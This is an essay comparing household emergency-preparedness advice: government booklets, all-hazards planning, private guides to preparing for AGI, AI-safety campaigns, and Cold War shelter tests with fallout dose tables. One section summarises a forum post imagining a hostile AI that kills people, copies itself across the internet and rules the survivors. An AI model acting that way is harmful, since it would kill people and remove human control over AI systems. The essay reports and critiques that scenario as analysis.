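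Ireland's booklet, the Office of Emergency Planning's *Be Emergency Ready*, gives a daily amount of water but doesn't say how many days' worth to store. It reached homes some twenty months after Storm Éowyn hit the country in January 2025. A review of the storm had recommended a checklist for coping without power, water and communications for up to 72 hours, according to The Irish Times' *All households in Ireland to get emergency preparation booklet in coming weeks* (2026). The booklet instead tells readers that "some preparation is better than no preparation at all", which may encourage people who would find a week's supplies too expensive. But a family can't tell when it has enough, as with the earth in *Protect and Survive*. The British Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) nevertheless cited Ireland as a country that uses the three-day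 advice.

Until October 2026, Britain also avoided recommending a fixed amount of emergency supplies. The UK Government's website *Get prepared for emergencies* suggested supplies for "a few days" and said there was no standard figure for water, though each person would need at least 2.5 to 3 litres a day to survive, or 10 to cover basic cooking and hygiene as well. Be Ready, the campaign that replaced it on 22 October 2026, recommends up to nine litres of water and three days of food, according to *‘Be Ready’ won’t keep us safe. We need to ‘Protest and Survive’* (2026) by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which opposes the campaign. The old nuclear booklet recommended about 16 litres of drinking water per person for fourteen days. The new total is a little over half that, but it is meant to last only three days, so the daily amount has more than doubled.

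Belgium's kit is meant to fit in a backpack so that people can grab it when they evacuate, but three days of water at 3 to 10 litres a day weighs 9 to 30 kilograms per person, even without the food. Supplies for staying at home and a bag for evacuating serve different purposes, and the earlier British website treated them separately.

War is the most awkward subject for these guides. Belgium's guide avoids the word, although its kit includes iodine tablets, which protect only the thyroid gland, and only against radioactive iodine. They would most likely be used after a reactor accident. In its launch notice for Be Ready, the Cabinet Office presents the campaign as help with "everyday emergencies". Will Driscoll of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, described the range of emergencies as running from food shortages to war. In *Action stations*, Driscoll (2026) contrasted the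 British approach with Sweden's, and wrote that Swedes had read their booklet and that storing food there was not uncommon. He based this on conversations with European friends, so it is weak evidence that Sweden's franker booklet worked better.

Neither the Irish booklet nor the British launch notice mentions AI. The closest item on the Irish list is cyberattack, for which the booklet gives the same advice as for a storm, apart from additions such as a paper road map in case satellite navigation fails.

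The method of delivery matters because people may not be able to look up advice during an emergency. An Post, the Irish postal service, was to take three weeks from 21 September to deliver the booklets, according to Leitrim County Council's *Be Emergency Ready Toolkit Lauched* (2026). Britain is relying on more than five hundred organisations to pass on its messages, and on radio and social media advertising to reach older people and families with young children. This is cheap and easy to update, but the Cabinet Office itself lists phones and the internet among the services that may fail. Politics Home's *Government Criticised Over 'Lacklustre' National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026) reported complaints within a day of the launch. In September, Politics Home's *Tories Draw Up Plans To Give Every Household Civilian Emergency Pamphlet* (2026) reported that the opposition Conservatives had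 already been planning a pamphlet for every household.

### The case for preparing for everything

The best-known argument for general preparation came from the American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963 and spent decades studying how communities behave in disasters. In *The Case for a Generic Rather Than Agent Specific Approach to Disasters* (1992), he argued that planners should stop sorting disasters by cause because most of the tasks are the same. FEMA now gives much the same reason for having a single base plan.

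Quarantelli distinguished the demands created by a disaster from those created by the response to it. Disaster demands, such as sandbagging in a flood or decontamination after a chemical leak, differ from case to case. Response demands, such as gathering information, finding staff and deciding who is in charge, recur almost everywhere. He also thought that the cause was often a poor guide to what a disaster would be like. A flash flood has more in common with a sudden toxic release than with a river that rises over a week, because the first two leave hardly any time to warn people. Separate plans for every danger cost more and may contradict one another. They also cannot cover a danger that nobody thought of, which is a strong point in favour of general preparation for technologies that have not yet caused a disaster.

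The household lists support his point. Someone who had maintained an American millennium-bug kit would already own most of what the Irish government recommended in 2026. The main additions are power banks for phones, copies of documents in a waterproof bag, and a note of where to turn off the gas and electricity. The lists overlap because people lack water, food, light, warmth, medicine and news when services stop, whatever the cause.

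But Quarantelli was writing about communities and organisations. A fire service can adapt a general plan to the emergency because it has instruments, specialists and people whose job is to find out what has happened. A family has none of these and may have only a few minutes to act, when the demands that matter are mostly those that differ from case to case.

### When to go in and when to get out

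In 2003 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a guide to help individuals prepare for terrorist attacks. It gives different advice for four kinds of attack. After a chemical attack, people need to reach clean air very quickly. After a radiological attack, in which a conventional bomb scatters radioactive material, they should avoid breathing in the dust. After a nuclear explosion they need to avoid fallout, and after a biological attack they need to get medical help and limit further exposure.

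Whether people should stay indoors depends on where the attack happens, and staying may be fatal if it happens inside the building. If somebody releases a chemical outdoors, the guide's advice is to go into the nearest building, shut the windows and turn off the ventilation. If the release is inside the building, people should open a window for fresh air or get out. Similarly, if a radiological bomb goes off in the street, people in an undamaged building should stay there, but if it goes off inside, they should cover their nose and mouth and leave at once.

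Even when staying indoors is the right choice, people need to know which danger they face. A basement is usually the best room in the house for sheltering from fallout, but it can be a poor refuge from a chemical cloud because some toxic gases are heavier than air and collect in low places. People sheltering from a chemical cloud should air the room as soon as the cloud has passed, perhaps within an hour or two. Leaving a fallout shelter that early would expose them to radiation near its worst. In a biological attack, there may be no cloud or explosion to react to, and people may learn of the attack only days later, when the first victims fall ill.

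Specific advice can be wrong or go out of date. RAND's 2003 guide advised people to move out of the path of the fallout within minutes of a nuclear explosion if they could, and to shelter only if they couldn't. New York's 2022 video, like FEMA's current guidance, puts shelter first. Someone who remembered the RAND guide might be out in the street when the newer advice would have them in a basement. Avoiding the fallout is difficult partly because people on the ground can't easily tell which way the cloud is going, since the wind high up may blow in a different direction from the wind in the street.

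### Which advice carries over

Supplies, a written list of contacts, and some knowledge of first aid and of how to turn off the gas are useful in different kinds of emergency. They help people live without services and reduce the number who have to go out or call for help. They do not directly protect against blast, toxic gas or radiation, but they can let someone stay in a place that is already safe.

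Whether to shelter or leave depends on the hazard, as do the choice of room, whether to seal or air it, when to come out, and the need for special items such as iodine tablets. The usual all-hazards advice is to listen to the radio for instructions. This works well for a forecast flood or a two-day power cut, but officials must know what has happened and people must be able to receive the broadcast in time to act. Fallout may arrive within 15 minutes, and a chemical cloud can arrive sooner.

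A general booklet therefore needs a few specific rules for dangers that leave no time to ask for advice, such as "get inside after a nuclear explosion" and "get out if the gas is in your building". These would take up perhaps a page. A government can put nuclear advice next to the list of tinned food, as Sweden did in its 2024 booklet, though officials elsewhere may fear the questions New Yorkers asked in 2022.

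The three-day figure also suits some emergencies better than others. Three days covers most ordinary power cuts and the period when fallout is most dangerous. A severe pandemic or the loss of a national grid could last for months, and a 72-hour kit would then mainly give others three days in which they must restore supplies.

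## What guides for advanced AI tell individuals to do

No government appears to have published household advice on surviving a disaster caused by AI. The nearest official equivalent is the advice on cyberattacks in booklets such as Ireland's. Private authors have written the AI guides, usually for forums and newsletters whose readers already worry about AI. Some guides cover preparing for a pandemic or a long power cut, others cover preparing for an economy that hardly needs human workers, and one is about trying to survive an AI that is killing people. Campaign groups, which expect a catastrophe that nobody could survive, ask people to help prevent it instead.

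### Disruption that people can live through

The *Singularity Survival Guide* (2025) says the singularity could come within 5 to 20 years. If daily life then became a paradise, anyone who died in a car crash the year before would have lost far more than the rest of a normal lifespan. The guide covers road accidents first, then drug overdoses, suicide, violence, infections, heart disease and stroke. It advises readers to drive less, keep naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), get vaccinated and control their blood pressure. A short final part on social upheaval recommends two weeks of food and water, a plan for leaving a crowded city, several sources of income, and a group of people who would help one another.

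The creator calls the guide evidence-based and offers a "Deep Research" report, presumably written by an AI research tool, on each danger. But statistics on car crashes are not evidence of how AI might interrupt the food supply, and the creator's announcement doesn't explain the choice of two weeks.

Norman wrote his checklist after someone asked how to prepare for AI going badly wrong, and he calls it his current best guess. He thinks it is most likely to help in AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks. Like other all-hazards guides, it recommends measures that are cheap, useful in many situations and don't depend on predicting what will happen, but its reason for preparing is AI. Official guides rarely limit how much to prepare, whereas Norman suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds, then going back to helping prevent the bad outcomes. He is dismissive of full-scale prepping,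 which he considers more an aesthetic choice than a calculated one.

*How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan*, from the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, makes the less public-spirited argument that a plan is valuable partly because most people won't make one. It says most of its eight items would benefit everybody, but some advantages, such as getting to the toilet paper first, depend on other people being unprepared. British officials had the same problem in mind when they discouraged stockpiling before the millennium. The article advises readers to write the plan down but not to act on it yet, and certainly not to cash in their savings because of a prediction. The first item is to practise equanimity. *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI*, a personal plan from 2024, begins with staying alive and says there isn't much anyone can do to get ready "except wait".

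### A proposal that few readers wanted

Someone on LessWrong tried to work out from scratch what a household should prepare for. The proposal, *Do you want a first-principled preparedness guide to prepare yourself*, was on the forum by April 2024. Its author had looked through lists by preppers and by the Scandinavian and American governments, and had found no explanation of why they recommend what they do. The new guide would rank each measure by how much risk it removes for its price. In symbols, the method amounts to:

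score = sum over all scenarios of (chance of dying in the scenario × share of that chance the measure removes) ÷ cost

A bicycle with luggage bags might help only slightly in any one disaster, but it could score well because it is cheap and helps in many. The probabilities would come mainly from forecasters with a track record, such as those on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions.

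The sample calculation depends heavily on guesses, and the author warned that the whole post was "from the hip". The author assumes a 25% chance of a catastrophe this century and that 15% of such catastrophes are pandemics. From this, the author puts a reader's risk of death at about 0.009% a year, compared with at most 0.006% from hurricanes in Louisiana. But those assumptions give a 3.75% chance of a catastrophic pandemic per century, or roughly 0.0375% a year. The 0.009% figure therefore also requires the pandemic to kill about a quarter of the people exposed to the risk, an assumption the author doesn't state. The hurricane figure uses the death toll of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and assumes that such a storm will strike every five years, which the author admits is based on intuition.

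For pandemics, the draft advice includes up to 200 high-grade face masks and kitchen storage filled with 50% rice and pasta, 40% dried beans and lentils, and 10% oil. The author gave much less advice for AI. He or she suggested that AI might ignore people while destroying their habitat, as people do with owls, and that a family living where an AI planned a uranium mine might need bicycles, a tent and fishing gear. The author admitted making this example up on the spot.

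The author also criticised the official advice to store 72 hours of food, arguing that it probably prevents few deaths because hunger becomes dangerous only after a week or two, and famines can last for years. This criticism is fair for food but weaker for water, which people can't go without for more than a few days.

The post was partly a test of demand, and the author conceded in the comments that LessWrong readers didn't seem interested. One reader replied at length and asked whether people follow the guides that already exist. That question concerns the factor *a* in the lives-saved product, and the proposed score omits that factor. The same reader argued that losing clean air, shelter, water or food calls for much the same preparations whatever the cause. The reader also preferred a flow chart to a fixed shopping list, since a list that includes pasta doesn't suit someone who can't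 eat gluten. The author liked the flow chart and agreed that it might be better to begin with biological risks, because AI was "much harder to prepare for". The poor reception is weak evidence about the wider public because, as the reader pointed out, the post was long and demanding and the forum's interests had moved on.

### An economy that hardly needs human workers

Benjamin Todd used to run 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends knowing people who follow AI closely, building up savings, becoming a citizen of a country likely to control AGI wealth, and finding a safe place outside the cities. He explained in a Future of Life Institute interview, *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), that if AI replaces most human labour, wages may collapse while investments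 grow very fast. People without savings would then depend on whatever their government shares out, which is why citizenship matters to him. He estimated that a newcomer on a US work visa could apply for citizenship after five to seven years, but the law normally requires five years of permanent residence first, and many people wait a long time for that. Todd isn't moving to the United States himself. He called it too much of a personal sacrifice, but wondered whether he would regret staying away.

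Todd's evidence is mostly economic reasoning and his own experience of COVID-19, when leaving London early made his year more pleasant. His advice on resilience is ordinary: friends, exercise, perhaps a therapist. He likes the idea of living in the countryside, partly because it would be somewhat safer in a biological or nuclear emergency. One habit he described comes close to an emergency plan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he followed a published forecast of the chance of a nuclear strike on London, which let him ignore most of the news. He would have considered leaving if the chance had risen sharply.

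John-Clark Levin wrote *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) for people who ask what they should do differently if he is right about AI. He is head of research at Kurzweil Technologies, according to his Free Press author profile (*John-Clark Levin*). He estimates a more than 50% chance of AGI before 2030 and a more than 80% chance before 2037.

| Levin's advice | His reason |
|---|---|
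| Take the family trip to Italy now | Money will add less to life after AGI, or AGI will have killed the traveller |
| Avoid motorcycles, hard drugs and other lifestyle risks | Longer lifespans would make an early death more costly |
| Don't rush into having children | Fertility medicine will be far better in the 2030s |
| Copy irreplaceable files to drives kept offline | A sudden cyberattack could destroy data on computers or in the cloud |
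| Don't treat medical conditions as permanent | A doctor's "never" may mean 5 to 20 years |
| Don't go overboard on environmentalism | AGI will bring better tools for repairing the damage |
| Give up quick digital rewards | AGI will make them even easier to get |
| Spend time with elderly relatives | Most won't live long enough to benefit from longevity medicine |
| Rethink privacy | Future AI will be able to identify people in today's footage |
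| Build human relationships | Jobs that depend on them will be the hardest to automate |
| Grow in virtue | Intelligence will no longer set people apart |

Only the advice to keep an offline backup resembles emergency preparation, and it protects photographs and unfinished novels rather than lives. Levin supports the lifestyle advice by noting that accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58% of the risk of death among Americans aged 15 to 44. Most of the other reasons are forecasts. The advice on children is the riskiest, because a woman who waits for fertility treatments that arrive ten years late can't get those years back.

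*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) was written by someone who was planning a career and found the available advice shallow or meant for a tiny elite. It offers a useful test: each recommendation should be worth following even if nothing transformative happens for fifteen years. The test is needed because people can justify preparing early by saying it takes little effort or sacrifice, and that reasoning "can justify almost anything". Levin's offline backup and time with grandparents pass the test, but postponing children because of expected medical advances does not.

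The same author's essay cites more research than the other private guides, including a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they were faster. Newer tools have since overtaken the ones tested. Most of the advice is about work, such as keeping the hard and ambiguous tasks for oneself and learning to judge when AI is wrong. To guard against cyberattacks, the essay also advises using a password manager and a hardware security key (a small device that proves the owner's identity), distrusting unexpected messages that demand haste, and confirming important requests through another channel. One person refused to read the essay because the prose looked machine-made. The author replied that Anthropic's Claude had helped with the wording and with finding sources, but that the central ideas were their own and that they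 had edited every word.

### Spend now or save now

Levin and Todd give nearly opposite advice about money. Levin thinks people in their thirties or younger are usually better off spending a dollar today than after 2050, whereas Todd wants them to save. The dispute is easier to follow as another small sum. Saving a dollar beats spending it if

p × g × m > 1

where p is the chance that the saver is alive and money still matters, g is how many times the dollar has multiplied, and m is how much an extra dollar would then add to the saver's life compared with now. Levin expects m to be small because most things will be cheap. Todd expects g to be large because the world will be desperate for capital to build data centres, factories and robots. He adds that m could stay high if money could buy things that nobody can buy today, above all extra years of healthy life.

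In the comments on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a reader argued for saving by imagining $1,000 that grows to $1,000,000 by 2040. With that return, saving would be better than spending unless p × m is below one in a thousand, but the investment would have to grow by about 64% a year for 14 years. Levin replied that people can't usually get such an expected return. He also thought that time would become scarcer than goods and that governments would limit what the rich could buy. He guessed that someone who skipped a trip to Italy and entered the age of AGI with $107,500 instead of $100,000 would gain no measurable share of the resources beyond the solar system. The reader thought that even a tiny share might be worth more than anything on sale in 2026.

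The practical advice differs less than the slogans do. Levin explained that he mainly meant young people saving for a retirement much like one in 2026, and he also endorsed an emergency fund. The reader agreed with him on the first point. Todd pointed out that people who spend everything will have no pension if AGI doesn't come, while an extra holiday or two would add little to their happiness. He cited a standard economic model of saving, in which even a substantial chance that money becomes useless justifies spending only 1 or 2% more than normal.

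Others have had the same argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *How much money should we be saving for retirement*. One participant would save only if retirement were five to ten years away, and another expected thousandfold returns from AI-related companies. Nobody has data on returns during a singularity, so neither side can settle the value of g.

The guides also differ on debt and children. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz advises people who fear that AI will destroy everything of value to live a broadly normal life, including careers, retirement savings and children, because these keep their value in many futures. He warns against large debts, whose costs can mount quickly. Todd sees a possible advantage in long-term fixed-rate loans, which would be easy to repay in a boom. Todd would be tempted to delay having children if he had no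 preference between starting a family now and in five years. Norman disagrees with Levin most about children, and thinks having them is probably good despite the risk from AI.

### Trying to outlive a hostile AI

*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, a forum post for people who expect an AI catastrophe, is the only one of these guides that deals mainly with AI that kills people. It argues that a wise person tries to prevent nuclear war but also builds a bunker, and that even a tiny chance of survival is better than giving up.

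The advice depends on why the AI kills people. If it only wants the atoms in their bodies, the author recommends distance, ideally a colony on Mars or a copy of one's mind beamed towards a habitable planet. For the near term, the author suggests a good boat, since the ocean would probably be a low-priority source of material, or a home in a region with little ore. If the AI kills only people who threaten it, the best protection is to be harmless, which mainly means not building a rival AI. If a hostile state directs the AI against one nationality, the author advises people of that nationality to move to a neutral country. This conflicts with Todd's advice to seek citizenship in a leading AI power, since such a country would be a likely target. If the AI sees all humans as a threat, the author expects the danger to pass within seconds, once the AI has copied itself across the internet, and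 advises survivors to accept its rule and adapt.

The author supports all this with analogies and imagined cases, and cites no test or calculation. The author argues that an AI would spare harmless people, just as a god wouldn't bother to kill ants. One reader replied that humans kill a lot of ants, and that an AI would spare a person only if they were useful to it or if killing them took more resources than they use up. Another suggested that exhaust from millions of the AI's missiles could poison the atmosphere and kill people it had never targeted, including those on boats.

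### Political action instead of preparation

Campaign groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ask people to take political action rather than buy boats or store tinned food. MIRI, which has studied advanced AI for over two decades, expects the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to end in human extinction. It therefore asks people to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington for an international halt. British anti-nuclear campaigners took a similar approach when they answered *Protect and Survive* with *Protest and Survive*.

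An earlier and longer page, MIRI's *Take Action*, suggests starting conversations about the danger, as well as careers and donations. It favors communication that reaches many people, such as a podcast with hundreds of listeners, over private conversations, and warns against manipulation and party politics. MIRI also cautions its supporters not to assume that an action is worth taking just because something must be done.

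ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, asks for much less time. Its *How You Can Help* offers online tools for emailing, writing to or phoning lawmakers in one to three minutes, and weekly tasks for people who can spare five minutes. The first item for individual Americans in its *How to Help* is a form for contacting senators. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* has a similar form, and PauseAI US's *Nationwide Action Workshop* advertised online training in how to contact Congress effectively.

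ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises supporters to begin conversations with something the other person already cares about, such as bridge safety or climate change, and to avoid jargon. It supplies quotations from AI company leaders, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. It tells supporters to admit uncertainty and listen first, but also to steer a sceptic's objection back to the core message.

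These groups offer more evidence that experts are worried than that a phone call would help. ControlAI says every call, email and letter makes "a massive difference" but gives no figures. The lives-saved product doesn't fit this kind of action well, because a letter to a senator protects the writer no more than anyone else. If the letter contributes to a treaty that prevents extinction, everybody benefits, including people who never wrote.

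*March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge to come, because a small march can send the wrong message. As of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged.

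## Physical tests and casualty estimates for nuclear advice

Engineers have tested much of the advice for surviving nuclear war, whereas nobody can rehearse an AI takeover. Families have dug shelters from written instructions, and researchers have set off hundreds of tons of explosive near the same kinds of shelter. Researchers calculate what the tests can't show, such as the radiation dose people would receive in different buildings. Strong evidence shows that shelter works against fallout from a single explosion. In an all-out war it would save a smaller share of the people in danger, and some of those it saved might later starve.

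### Untrained families and written instructions

Cresson Kearny, an engineer and geologist, joined the civil defence project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 1964. He tested survival instructions by giving them to people with no training. The laboratory's *Expedient shelter construction and occupancy experiments* covers trials in Colorado in winter, Utah in summer and Florida in spring. Families, most of them from towns, drove to a rural site and built a shelter with hand tools. They received the illustrated, step-by-step instructions only when the trial began. The laboratory offered a cash bonus for finishing within 36 or 48 hours, depending on the design, and all but one of the families or groups of families earned it.

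Some families dug a trench and roofed it with doors or logs, and others used the family car. One family stayed in its log-covered trench for 77 hours straight. The laboratory also had four above-ground designs for places with shallow soil or a high water table, with protection factors of 250 to 500. Machinery didn't always speed up the work. Builders in Alabama used a bulldozer to dig a trench for 50 people but lost time to rain.

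Kearny and Chester (1978), in *Blast Tests of Expedient Shelters in the DICE THROW Event*, put the protection factor of a small-pole shelter covered with three feet of earth at more than 500. They also reported that a Soviet design with one narrow air duct became dangerously hot in summer trials in Tennessee, a danger that radiation calculations alone would not have revealed. They warned that a day of full occupancy in warm weather could kill people. Oak Ridge therefore developed an air pump that families could make at home.

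These trials are good evidence that ordinary people can build a very effective fallout shelter in two days, but much weaker evidence that they would. The families had agreed to take part, could earn a bonus and faced no evacuation traffic. They also had a car, a place to dig and the strength to dig. In the lives-saved product, the trials support a high value of r, the fall in the chance of dying, but provide little evidence about a, the extra share of people who act because of a guide.

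### Blast tests

A trench that stops radiation is little use if the blast crushes it. Engineers measure blast overpressure in pounds per square inch (psi). A large weapon badly damages most wood-frame houses at 2 psi and most buildings at 5 psi. In an early test in Colorado, researchers set off 500 tons of TNT, exposing twelve home-made shelters to pressures from 3 to 29 psi. Kearny and Chester (1974), in *Blast Tests of Expedient Shelters*, reported damage to only one, a door-covered trench at 5 psi with an open entrance.

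The next test was meant to find the shelters' limits. In the DICE THROW event on 6 October 1976, the Defense Nuclear Agency exploded 628 tons of fertiliser and fuel oil in New Mexico, producing about the same air blast as a one-kiloton nuclear explosion at ground level. Oak Ridge tested 18 shelters there, four of them half-size models, at pressures from 5.8 to 53 psi. A small-pole shelter with heavy home-made blast doors was undamaged at 53 psi, and the pressure inside rose by only 1.5 psi. A Soviet pole-covered trench was badly damaged at less than 7 psi. Two designs that used materials from an ordinary American home gave good protection up to about 6 psi, but a trench roofed with rugs was unsatisfactory.

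Even the weaker designs would be a large improvement on a house. Kearny and Chester pointed out that a single weapon exposes only a quarter as much land to blast pressures of 7 psi or more as it does to 2 psi or more. A family whose shelter could withstand 7 psi would therefore be safe from blast in about three-quarters of the area where its house might collapse or burn. The shelter would have to stand apart from the house in case the house caught fire.

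On 28 June 1978 the agency carried out a smaller test, MISERS BLUFF, in the Arizona desert. Its air blast matched that of a 0.2-kiloton nuclear explosion. Kearny, Chester and York (1980), in *Blast Tests of Expedient Shelters in the Misers Bluff Event*, reported that an improved small-pole shelter survived 90 psi except for its door, which the suction behind the blast wave tore open. They would trust the design only up to about 50 psi in a large explosion. With three feet of earth on top, two light plywood shelters were too weak to use even against fallout.

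Kearny and colleagues were cautious because the blast from a bigger weapon lasts longer. Its duration grows with the cube root of the energy, so a one-megaton explosion, with 5,000 times the energy of the MISERS BLUFF test, would press on a shelter for about 17 times as long. A Chinese design with an A-shaped frame withstood 44 psi in Arizona with one broken wall pole, but the researchers considered its main room unsafe above about 7 psi from a large weapon because the bare earth walls at the bottom would probably squeeze inward. The tests also left out nuclear radiation and most of the heat. They are fairly good evidence for the strongest designs, but much weaker evidence for a door-covered trench near a city hit by a megaton weapon.

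### From the tests to *Nuclear War Survival Skills*

Kearny (1979) put the results into a handbook for the public, *Nuclear War Survival Skills*, which gave instructions for six fallout shelters, the air pump and a home-made radiation meter, as well as designs for blast shelters. He limited the main instructions to things that untrained people could make within 48 hours from widely available materials. Oak Ridge researchers had revised these instructions over eight years as families tried them out. The book also covers water, cooking whole grains and beans, sanitation, and medical care without a doctor. An expanded edition followed in 1987.

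Kearny's plan depended on warning. He expected an attack to follow days or months of worsening crisis. He thought the Soviet Union would first empty its own cities, that American satellites would detect this within a day, and that Americans would then have several days to leave town and dig shelters. He believed the instructions could save millions of lives if a large fraction of the population followed them in time. The building trials support his claims about digging, but they can't show that people would have several days' warning.

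### How quickly fallout decays

Fallout contains many radioactive substances. Those that decay fastest give off much of the early radiation, so the dose rate drops steeply at first and then more slowly. A simple rule describes this well enough for planning:

dose rate after t hours = dose rate after 1 hour × t^(−1.2)

Seven times the time means about a tenth of the rate. If the rate is 1,000 roentgens an hour one hour after the explosion, it is about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. (A roentgen is an older unit of radiation exposure. For planning purposes, 100 roentgens correspond to a dose of about 1 gray.)

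Adding up the rate over time gives the total dose between two moments, t₁ and t₂:

dose = 5 × dose rate after 1 hour × (t₁^(−0.2) − t₂^(−0.2))

From hour 1 to hour 48, a person outdoors in this example would receive 5 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.461), or about 2,700 roentgens. Dividing that dose by a shelter's protection factor gives the dose inside the shelter.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Response Planning* (2009) estimates how many healthy adults would die at each radiation dose. Without treatment, fewer than 5% die at 100 roentgens, 30 to 50% at 300, and 95 to 100% at 600, so the dose that kills half is probably a little above 300. Children and injured people are at greater risk. Treatment improves the odds of survival but might be available to few people. *Radiation emergency preparedness in the middle east* (Ben Saad, Dergaa and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a 10-kiloton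 explosion in a large American city would require 42,000 burn beds, with 1,333 available.

| Protection factor | Dose from hour 1 to hour 48 (roentgens) | Dose from hour 1 to day 14 (roentgens) | Likely result of the 48-hour dose without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (outdoors) | 2,700 | 3,440 | Death |
| 3 | 900 | 1,150 | Almost certain death |
| 10 | 270 | 340 | Death for somewhere between 5 and 50% |
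| 40 | 67 | 86 | Survival, perhaps with some nausea |
| 200 | 13 | 17 | No immediate illness |

In this example, going indoors is not enough, because people in a house with a protection factor of 3 would still receive nearly three times the dose that kills half of those exposed. A factor of 10, which FEMA considers adequate, would leave many people seriously ill and some dying. FEMA's standard suits the lighter fallout over most of the area affected by a small weapon, but would be too low close downwind of a large ground-level explosion. Raising the factor from 40 to 200 matters much less for immediate survival, although it lowers the later risk of cancer.

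About 78% of the dose from hour 1 to day 14 arrives by hour 48, which supports the Home Office's instruction to spend the first two days in the inner refuge. But anyone in this example who moved back outdoors on the third day would receive another 740 roentgens or so by day 14. The body tolerates radiation better when it is spread over weeks, but that dose could still kill. A one-hour trip at that point would add about 10 roentgens, a risk worth taking for water if the family had run out.

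The rule matches more detailed calculations reasonably well. In a model of Washington, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put the dose rate near the Capitol at about 360 roentgens an hour after one hour, 130 after two hours and 3 after two days. From the first figure, the rule gives 157 after two hours and 3.5 after two days. But it holds only for a single explosion. Each further explosion upwind adds fresh fallout, which decays rapidly at first, so families in a long attack couldn't count on the radiation falling steadily from the first day.

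### Protection in ordinary buildings

Most people would have to shelter in whatever building was closest. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Planning Factors* (2011) recalculated the protection factors of common American buildings and concluded that Cold War surveys may have underestimated them.

| Building | Basement | Ground floor | Top floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-storey house with vinyl siding | 22–46 | 2–4 | 2–3 |
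| Two-storey house with brick siding | 31–62 | 3–8 | 3–5 |
| Brick terraced house | Not calculated | 12–70 | 5–30 |
| Three-storey flats with vinyl siding | Not calculated | 3–7 | 3–5 |
| Three-storey flats with brick siding | Not calculated | 4–11 | 4–8 |
| Three-storey office with brick-faced concrete walls | Not calculated | 8–126 | 3–7 |

The choice of room can matter more than the choice of building. Going from the bedroom to the basement of a house with vinyl siding cuts the dose by a factor of about 7 to 23. In the office building, the best place on the ground floor gives at least 18 times as much protection as anywhere on the top floor, where fallout lies on the roof overhead. In taller buildings, the middle floors are usually safer than the top or the bottom. "Go to the basement or the middle of a large building" is therefore much better advice than "go indoors".

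People without a basement get the least protection from fallout. Flats with vinyl siding might reduce the radiation dose by a factor of 7 at best, and a car by a factor of only about 2. The most useful instruction for these people is to run to a better building before the fallout arrives, so they need to know beforehand which nearby building to use.

### One explosion in one city

FEMA's standard case, a 10-kiloton explosion at ground level, became the first of 15 national planning scenarios in 2005, according to *United States medical preparedness for nuclear and radiological emergencies* (DiCarlo, Homer and Coleman, 2021). The scenario represents a terrorist bomb rather than a missile attack. FEMA did not widen its planning guidance to include larger weapons and explosions in the air until 2022.

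Brooke Buddemeier and Michael Dillon of Livermore modelled such explosions in Washington and Los Angeles for the laboratory's 2009 study. They divided each city into blocks and combined the dose inside a shelter with the dose people would receive walking out of the fallout. In the Washington case, fallout reaches the Capitol, 1.6 miles from the explosion, after about ten minutes. A person outdoors there would then receive a possibly fatal dose in less than 15 minutes.

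A person who sheltered near the Capitol until an hour after the explosion would receive 268 roentgens at a protection factor of 3, 80 at a factor of 10 and 8 at a factor of 100. Walking out then would add about 62. A person who left 15 minutes after the explosion would receive about 250 on the walk alone. A person who stayed in the best shelter for a day would receive about 17 in total, including the walk.

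These results also show why staying longer isn't always better. The dose inside a wooden house keeps growing quickly, so people in one near the Capitol would receive the lowest total dose by leaving after about 45 minutes. Near St. Vincent's Medical Center in Los Angeles, a person in such a house would receive 460 roentgens even with the best timing, while someone in a large building would receive 20 after staying for about four days. Telling everyone to stay put for 24 hours would therefore do harm in some places, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory considered this less dangerous than people leaving good shelters too early.

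The model is also relevant to RAND's 2003 advice to move out of the path of the fallout if possible. That advice makes sense if the fallout forms a regular cigar shape that people can leave by walking sideways. But when Buddemeier and Dillon plotted the pattern over Washington for the weather on one day in each month of 2006, many of the patterns were irregular or split in two. People ten miles from the explosion might have half an hour before the fallout arrived and could in principle get out in time, but they would have to know immediately where it would land.

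Official evacuation routes can increase people's exposure to radiation. In the 2011 study, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory compared three ways out of a neighbourhood about 1.4 miles from another modelled explosion in Washington. The city's official route led through some of the heaviest fallout. A person who took it 15 minutes after the explosion would receive about 530 roentgens, and one who waited an hour would receive 185.

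The same study estimates that if everyone in the Washington region stayed outdoors for four days, fallout would kill 82,000 people and injure 48,000. If everyone sheltered at a protection factor of 10, the total of 130,000 casualties would fall by more than 93%. Sheltering in the best building nearby would prevent 98% of the casualties, and sheltering at a factor of 40 would prevent nearly all of them. The estimates exclude people in areas of serious blast damage, who might die of other injuries.

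These percentages are high partly because the comparison is with people standing outside for four days, which hardly anyone would do. Many people would go indoors without having read any advice. The researchers also warned against using the 130,000 as a forecast. The results depend on the choice of city and weather too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported on another Livermore-led calculation in which fallout caused about 285,000 casualties without shelter and 125,000 with minimal protection such as a car.

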